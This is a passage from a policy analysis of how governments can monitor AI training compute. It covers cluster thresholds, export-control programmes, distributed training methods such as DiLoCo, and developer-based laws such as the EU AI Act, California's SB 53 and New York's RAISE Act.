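| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | Not supported |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |

Developers have trained most large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while 4-bit numbers are more common for running finished models. The order's phrase "for training AI" might therefore exclude the 4-bit column, but methods for training with 4-bit numbers exist.

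Some chips can exploit sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting doubled speed, although many training jobs cannot use it. BIS's proposal ruled out counting the doubled speed. Order 14110 did not address it, so someone who used the doubled speed could have read the order's threshold as about 25,000 H100s.

Two supercomputers planned for the US Department of Energy show how a cluster's measured capacity depends on which operations are counted. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and Equinox 10,000. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gives Nvidia's figure for the pair as 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second. This is 20,000 trillion operations per second per chip, a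 speed that a B200 approaches only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. By this count, Equinox alone has twice the threshold capacity in Order 14110, but it has less than half the threshold if its chips match the B200 and one counts 8-bit operations without sparsity.

The 2,000 B200s in the Malaysian example are clearly below the threshold. They perform 9 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, which is 9% of the threshold, or about 40% by Nvidia's most generous way of counting. They would have fallen outside these American definitions even if they had been in Texas. The Chinese company could have rented twenty clusters of this size, with no fast links between them, without any of them being large enough to report.

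### High and low thresholds

The main weakness of a high threshold is that it misses clusters like this one. A month on 2,000 B200s is enough for a serious training run, but the government would have learned nothing about the cluster under Order 14110.

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would certainly cover the Malaysian rental, which is about 280 times larger, but it would also cover a great deal else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but university departments, hospitals and ordinary companies can afford them. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exempt because they only reach the limit, while a single eight-chip B200 server exceeds it. LUMI, the public supercomputer in Finland, has about 5% of the capacity threshold in Order 14110 but nearly 300 times the limit in the draft treaty.

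Scher and colleagues derive the number 16 from the treaty's limits on training. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could break the approval rule in about a week but would find it impractical to break the ban. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The limit is already higher than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a note in *Article II* of the book's companion treaty, 16 is twice the number that the book called clearly safe.

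Critics can reply that 16 is far too low. At the same speed, a cluster of that size would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and developers have already trained models on that scale without a catastrophe. MIRI answers that nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous before training it, and that better methods will produce stronger models from the same amount of computation. Someone who shares MIRI's view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone may accept inspections of university server rooms for the sake of a safe margin, while anyone who thinks small clusters pose little danger will see those inspections as a large burden with no benefit.

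The treaty's limit would also be hard to enforce, whatever the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that governments would struggle to find clusters below 100 H100-equivalents, yet their draft requires governments to find clusters of 17. Honest universities would declare theirs, but a group that wanted to hide one would have a good chance of succeeding. Sales records, whistleblower protection and a ban on splitting up clusters to evade the limit are meant to address this. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would match the duty to what inspectors can check, but it would give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

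The right threshold also depends on what the law requires above it. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, mostly for detailed answers about models and security. A short form giving a cluster's location, owner and capacity would take far less time, so a government could reasonably require one for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents. Requiring a company to move its chips into another building and admit foreign inspectors is much more intrusive, and needs a much stronger justification for clusters of that size. None of the three American texts made this distinction, since each set only one size threshold for clusters.

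### How fixed thresholds age

A cluster needs about 50,500 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, but only 22,200 B200s, so the same threshold now covers clusters with fewer than half as many chips. According to Heise's *Zettascale10*, Oracle expects its Zettascale10 system to reach 16,000 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. That is 160 times the threshold, but the system extends over more than one data centre, so Order 14110 would have treated each site separately.

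Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested that updates might limit the number of additional companies covered. Limiting that number in practice means raising the threshold as hardware improves.

Progress in training methods is a reason to lower the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents over time. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. After a year, a cluster one third the size can therefore train an equally capable model in the same time. To keep covering the same level of ability, the limit would have to fall to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most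 consumer PC hardware, so the limit after three years would equal two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is a large part of their case for restricting research into better training methods as well as hardware.

The same rate would have reduced Order 14110's threshold from 10^20 in October 2023 to about 3.7 × 10^18 in October 2026. The 2,000 B200s in Malaysia have more than twice that capacity. The rate is a historical average, and progress in any one year may be much faster or slower, but the example suggests that a threshold left unchanged for three years can miss a lot, even though its hardware definition still looks demanding.

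Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to watch the few companies with the most computing power should raise it as hardware improves. A government that wants to know about every cluster that can produce a model of a certain ability should lower it and accept a much longer list of operators. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long. The draft treaty at least allows for quick changes. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the cluster limit immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

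### Permission for individual facilities

A government can also examine facilities one at a time. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which covered countries where advanced chips needed an export licence, except those in Country Group D:5. An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lists what applicants had to disclose to BIS: their current and potential customers, any relationships with companies on US sanctions lists, the computing power each type of use would require, and their plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access. Approved operators had to report every six months on their chips, how they were using them and who their customers were. BIS could attach further conditions, such as a cap on the computing power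 provided to customers from countries of concern.

This arrangement partly overcame the limits on American enforcement abroad. Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews, and BIS considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. In exchange for chips, the United States obtained access that it could not have demanded. The half-yearly reports were a weaker safeguard, because a customer could rent a cluster, train a model and leave before the next report was due.

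The programme also offered little to operators who could already buy chips freely. In October 2024 that included operators in Malaysia, unless they were buying for a company headquartered in China. The Singaporean operator in the example had no reason to open its customer list to BIS.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into national and universal versions. The universal version let a company build data centres in many countries under a single authorisation, as Mondaq explains, so BIS was vetting the company more than the facility. The US rule of November 2026 removed the data-centre programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule requires licences for Malaysia, which might have made the programme useful to the Singaporean operator. Advance approval is still available for the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving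 only certain preapproved companies are exempt from a new licence requirement. The rule's size threshold, 12 million TPP provided to certain foreign customers, can be met at one site or across "linked data centers".

BIS guidance from May 2025 directed exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. The 10-megawatt figure was a warning sign rather than a licensing threshold. Exporters can more easily ask about a building's power supply and check the answer against local records than count the chips inside.

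Ten megawatts can power roughly 6,000 H100s, if cooling and other overheads add a quarter to the servers' own consumption. It can also power about 4,500 B200s, which have the computing power of some 10,000 H100s, so this measure also becomes outdated as hardware improves. The 2,000 B200s in Malaysia would need about 4.5 megawatts. They would not have triggered the warning in a small building of their own, but a large commercial data centre would have triggered it whether it held those chips or only ordinary web servers.

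## Training runs spread over several sites

A training run, meaning the whole computation that produces one model, can now extend over several buildings, operators or countries. Big technology companies are joining distant data centres with private fibre, and smaller groups have trained models on machines connected over the ordinary internet. Until recently, training a large model required one large cluster, so a government could tell where large models were trained by monitoring the large clusters, but this method is becoming less reliable.

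### Why training stayed at one site

A model consists of parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In each training step, chips process a batch of text and calculate a small change to every parameter. To finish sooner, developers usually give many groups of chips a copy of the model and divide the batch among them, which is called data parallelism. Each group calculates slightly different changes, and the groups have to combine them before the next step or their copies will drift apart. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

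The next step cannot start until the slowest group has finished, so the speed of the connections matters a great deal. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compare these speeds in *Agora*. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data centre tens of gigabytes. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers.

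Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the update to each one is 2 bytes. A full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, so sending it once over a 100 Gbit/s link takes 16 seconds. A full exchange among several sites takes about 32 seconds, because the sites have to add their updates together and then send the totals back out. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute and the sites exchange updates after every step, a step takes 42 seconds in total and the chips are idle for about three quarters of the time. If the sites exchange updates only after every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 32, so the chips are idle for about 0.6% of the time.

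The general formula is:

share of time lost = c ÷ (H × s + c)

Here c is the time an exchange takes, s is the computing time per step, and H is the number of steps between exchanges. The formula assumes that the chips wait during each exchange. For the same model, it gives these losses:

| Link between sites | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Gbit/s | 3% | Under 0.01% |
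| 100 Gbit/s | 76% | 0.6% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 99.7% | 39% |

A developer can therefore build a faster link, exchange updates less often or compress them. If the updates were 100 times smaller, the 39% in the bottom row would fall to 0.6%. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, two groups are likely to take advantage of this: large cloud companies with clusters in several places, and communities that pool their machines over the internet.

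### Fast links between a company's own sites

Large companies spread training runs over several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that supplying five gigawatts in one place is hard, and that dividing the demand among several counties or states makes it easier.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The technology site Aigazine reports that training ran at over 96% of its normal speed. Nvidia sells networking equipment, so it had an interest in a good result.

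In October 2025 Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta and connected it to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. TechInformed reports that the network gained 120,000 miles of fibre in a year and serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own teams. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the network lets the company allocate many kinds of work among its sites, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. The "one job" may therefore be a collection of tasks that contribute to one model, which is easier to spread across sites than a single computation that has to synchronise at every step.

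Smaller operators can now buy such links too. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two data centres 52 miles apart at 111.2 Tbit/s. At that speed, the 32-second exchange in the example would take about 0.03 seconds. DriveNets tested the link by comparing racks at one site with a pair of racks at different sites, which is much less demanding than training across both clusters. Engineers call such connections "scale-across". Google's version, Virgo, is meant to make a whole campus work as one system (Tom's Hardware, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

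To estimate how far a company could take this approach, Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical run that uses 10 gigawatts spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would carry 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, so each exchange of data would take about 0.22 seconds. Epoch AI concludes that these exchanges would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

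Distance is a minor problem in this design, since a signal travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds. Capacity is a bigger problem. The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry 200,000 Gbit/s in total, so it would need nearly six seconds to send one set of updates for the 72-trillion-parameter model, which is longer than the batch takes to process. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need only about 3% of the cable's capacity to keep its loss near 5%. A run of the largest size that synchronises at every step is therefore likely to stay on one continent, though it could still cross national borders. A smaller one could cross an ocean.

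Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites as long as they can get enough power there. Spreading a training run over several sites adds network links that can fail and requires more permits under different regulatory regimes. Companies are still building bigger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

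### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind worked on exchanging updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a training method for clusters with poor connections between them. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

1. The developer gives each cluster a copy of the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each cluster trains its copy for H steps, often 500, without contacting the others. Chips inside a cluster still exchange updates at every step.
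3. Each cluster subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The clusters share these differences and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the original model. It also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
6. Every cluster replaces its copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

With k clusters, old shared parameters θ_old and a copy θ_i in cluster i, steps 3 to 5 are:

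Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ_old − θ_i)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 1.20 in one cluster and 1.10 in another. Subtracting each final value from the starting value gives −0.20 and −0.10, which average −0.15. Subtracting that average from 1.00 gives 1.15, the midpoint of the two results. If earlier rounds also raised this parameter, momentum pushes it somewhat higher.

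In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model across eight clusters that exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computation. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, their largest model had 400 million parameters, which was small even in 2023.

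The original method sent each full set of updates at once, which took a lot of bandwidth for a short time, and it made every cluster wait for the slowest. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in fragments while the chips continue to compute. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also removes most of the waiting. Each cluster works at its own pace, and a central synchroniser combines the updates that have arrived, so the other clusters can continue if one fails.

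Decoupled DiLoCo's tolerance of failures gives companies a reason to use it even where bandwidth is plentiful. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the available time on useful work. Conventional training reached 58%, even with a system for continuing on fewer chips after a failure.

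*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. In separate experiments, models trained with the two methods scored almost the same on benchmarks, at 64.1% and 64.4%.

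It is less clear how well this works with many more sites or much larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on earlier tests of DiLoCo in which going from one cluster to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 clusters, it estimates that a developer would need six times as much computation to get an equally good model. The 2026 results look better for eight clusters, but the largest model in that comparison had 9 billion parameters, whereas Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion.

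### Training over the public internet

The first large training runs over the internet were slow and only moderately successful. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were idle 18% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) set a record in March 2026 with a 72-billion-parameter model. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. Each 20 minutes of computing required only 70 seconds of communication, over connections with download speeds of 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of 110 Mbit/s.

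The resulting model is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 had nearly twice as much training data, so the comparison is more useful for judging whether the method is feasible than for measuring exactly how much it lowers performance.

Avraham and colleagues (July 2026) trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only one part of the model, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. By these figures, roughly 26 H100s in one building could have done the same work in the same time.

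The last column below uses a standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data).

| Run | Participants | Efficiency | Approximate total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 14 | 82% of time spent computing | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 94.5% of time spent computing | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
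| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 330 | 63% of a data centre's efficiency | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4, which is no longer a leading model. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the largest runs overall. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030 because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips, which it considers a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

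Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, need less communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. Most of the machines only produce attempts, so they receive new versions of the model and send back text. They can also use a version a few steps out of date. The INTELLECT-2 project trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with over 800 machines, and used four times as much computing power to produce the attempts as to adjust the model. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a larger share of their work will be easy to spread across sites.

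### Consequences for rules about one building

A rule with a high capacity threshold would still cover the biggest runs, even if companies spread them out. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the smallest of the 23 sites has about 1,530 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Together they perform 5.5 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, over five times the threshold in Order 14110. A company would have to divide the run among more than 180 sites to keep them all below the threshold. The government would probably know about every site, though it might not know that they were all training the same model.

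Medium-sized runs are a bigger problem. If each participant in Covenant-72B brought only the minimum number of chips, a full round used 160 B200s, less than 1% of the order's threshold. A government that only wants to watch the leading developers can ignore such a run. But all three internet runs in the table exceeded the 10^22 operations above which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. The treaty would cover a single eight-chip B200 server but not a single home computer, so inspectors would have to discover that a home computer was part of a larger group. Epoch AI concludes that internet training limits the size of models that governments can regulate through large data centres.

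Network speed is becoming a poor test of whether machines form a single cluster. The links in Google's four-region training run were slower than the minimum in every cluster definition proposed by American lawmakers and officials, so each site would have counted separately. The draft treaty's test of joint workloads would have counted them together, and the US rule of November 2026 uses a similar idea, "linked data centers".

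Spreading a run across borders also weakens the host state's power to stop it. Suppose the Chinese company in the Malaysian example rented 1,000 B200s in Malaysia and 500 each in Thailand and Indonesia, and trained one model with DiLoCo. Malaysia could shut down half the chips, but the other two sites would each have a complete copy of the model as of the last exchange. With the 2026 version of the method, those sites could continue training without a pause. The three governments would have to act together to end the run. But if the same Singaporean operator ran all three sites, its records would cover the whole rental, and Singapore could demand them.

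Splitting a training run among several operators would give each only partial information about it, but more companies would hold contracts, payment records and network records. Someone also has to coordinate the work. Google's method has a central synchroniser. The organisers of Pluralis-8B ran a service that admitted each machine. Those of Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to coordinate participants, who uploaded their updates to storage run by the American company Cloudflare. Investigators would therefore have leads, provided they could obtain records from several companies, possibly in several countries, and match them to the same run.

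## The developer and the training run as the boundary

A developer-based rule adds up all the computation that went into a model, wherever it took place, and puts duties on the company that developed it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run over several sites. But a government can't base its jurisdiction under such a rule on the location of the chips, so the rule needs some other connection between the model and the state.

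### Three laws with training thresholds

In the European Union, that connection is supply to the market. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, even free of charge. The EU relies on the territorial principle. Because it regulates what companies supply on its territory, its jurisdiction does not depend on their nationality or where their machines are.

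The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

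California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure used in Executive Order 14110 (DLA Piper, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no clause on what connection a developer must have with California. In practice, a California court needs jurisdiction over the company, which usually requires a base in the state or business directed at it. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the omission matters mainly for companies based elsewhere.

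New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's definitions but specifies the connection a model must have to the state. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops American states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

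| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Local link | Supply on the EU market | None in the text; in practice, a base or business in California | Development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
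| Standing in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Delays in Europe and pressure from Washington

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for decisions about jobs, education and credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

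The two American laws are less secure, because a federal statute could override them. SB 53 itself provides that federal law prevails in a conflict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports. States would have kept other powers, such as deciding where companies may build data centres. Under a bipartisan draft bill in June, states could have regulated the use of AI within their borders but, for three years, not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under either proposal, states would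 have lost the power to set rules for training runs but kept their power over local buildings and users.

Congress has passed neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November 2026 that stricter state laws should remain in force. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Trahan's version probably has better prospects than a general ban on state rules.

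### The Malaysian training run

The Commission's guidelines offer a formula for estimating the computation in a training run from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the share of that speed that the chips achieve on average. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 chips in Malaysia together perform:

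2,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second

Dividing 10^25 by this rate gives 5.6 million seconds, or about 64 days. The run would pass 10^23, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, after 15 hours. It would take about 21 months to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American laws, so a company would have to rent ten times as many chips to reach it in 64 days. If the company trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, each of these times would halve, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

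Suppose the Chinese company trains for 70 days. If it then sells access to the model in the EU, builds it into an app there or uploads it for Europeans to download, it becomes the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk and must appoint an EU representative before the launch. If it offers the model only in China, the AI Act does not apply, even though the training run is the same.

It is less clear when the company would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. However, Article 2 exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that had not yet decided whether to sell in Europe could therefore argue that it had no obligations during training, and the EU might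 not learn of the model until it was finished.

### Models never sold locally

Some internal use counts as placing a model on the EU market. The guidelines give the example of a model used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that keeps its model private but uses it to run a service for European customers may therefore still be covered by the Act. But the Chinese company would be outside the Act if it used its model only for its own research in China.

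This is a serious gap for a law concerned with systemic risk. Someone could use an unreleased model in China to attack computer systems in Europe, and the developer would have had no duty under the Act to test the model first. The EU could try to justify a wider rule under the effects principle, but it is uncertain whether that principle applies to possible future harm.

A developer can also exclude the EU in clear, explicit terms. If another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This stops developers from supplying Europe through intermediaries without anyone being responsible, but it makes the intermediary answer for a training run that it did not conduct and may know little about.

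The American laws deal with private models more directly. Both require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The RAISE Act covers a model that a company develops partly in New York even if nobody there can buy it.

### Models built on someone else's weights

Many developers start from a model whose weights (its trained parameters) another company has published. The Commission normally regards the second developer as the provider of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the computation used in the original training. If the developer can't find or estimate that original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

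With 2,000 B200s, the Chinese company would reach these limits at very different times:

| Computation in the original model | One third | Time on 2,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 21 days |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 32 days |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 129 days |

The more computation the original model took, the more a company can use to train it further without becoming its provider. The Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model needs more computation to learn from the same amount of new data, so a fixed limit would treat its modifiers more harshly. A relative limit is a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed, but it measures danger poorly because removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original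 computation.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. A small company that fine-tunes another developer's very large model therefore seems to be exempt, even though both laws count the computation used in the original training run together with that used in later changes.

Distillation is another way to benefit from someone else's computation. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability at much lower cost. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the large model. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but MultiState notes that the final law does not.

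### Computation after the main training run

All three laws count fine-tuning, and the American ones expressly include reinforcement learning. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count, even if they taught the developer's staff how to train the model better.

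None of the thresholds counts the computation that customers use to run the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer, or if many copies work in parallel. At the rate in the example, 2,000 B200s running a model for a month would perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, almost half the EU threshold, without adding anything to the model's total. Two models with the same training total may therefore differ greatly in what their users can do with them. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but only if it knows about the model.

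### Developers out of reach

If the Chinese company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine, because courts generally do not enforce another state's regulatory penalties. Its stronger threat is to restrict sales. It can require a developer to recall a model from the market, and a company that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate. A recall would have much less effect on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

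California and New York reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers. A Chinese start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still have to publish basic information about the model before release and report critical safety incidents, but it would not face those penalties for failing to do so.

When a group of organisations or individuals develops a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, used several times the 10^23-operation threshold in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. If the coordinators of a similar project were anonymous, regulators would have no identifiable provider to fine.

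### Checking the developer's own count

A threshold on total computation depends heavily on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides whether it has reached the threshold. The EU does require a developer that notifies the Commission to estimate its computation to two significant figures and explain its method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A company that trained on the 2,000 B200s for 77 days would have used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It could report 9.3 × 10^24, which is within the margin, and would break the rules only if it knew that the figure was too low.

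The Commission can check the estimate against an approximation it accepts for many language models, six operations per parameter for each token. By that measure, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but only the developer's records show how many tokens it was trained on. If the developer claimed 8 trillion, the model would appear to be well below the threshold, and the Commission would need internal documents to prove otherwise.

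Rental records would help, but they would show only the maximum amount of computation the company could have done. In 64 days, 2,000 B200s can perform at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, and the company may have divided these among several models. The Commission's powers to request information and evaluate models are also aimed at the provider, not at a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The July 2026 amendment allows the Commission's AI Office to enter business premises, but only inside the EU and only when supervising certain AI systems rather than the models themselves.

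California has less information to check because SB 53 does not require developers to report how much computation they used. The attorney general therefore cannot tell from the required documents whether a company that publishes nothing is below the threshold or breaking the law. Whistleblowers, whom the law protects, may be the best source of this information. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. Its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act decides what large frontier developers must include in their disclosure statements, so it could require them to report the total computation used in training.

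The federal draft of June 2026 went further and would have required large frontier developers to give independent auditors full access to their records every six months. Auditors could have checked a company's calculations against its own logs, but a developer that denied having reached the threshold would not have hired an auditor.

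## Renting computing power across borders

A developer that trains a model on rented machines has a contract with the provider, so a government can regulate the rental instead of the data centre or the finished model. Policymakers call the arrangement remote access when the customer and the machines are in different countries. Most documented cases involve Chinese companies and American chips.

### What counts as remote access

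Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them. The policy debate is about customers who decide what the chips compute, though taken literally, the term would also include anyone who asks a chatbot a question.

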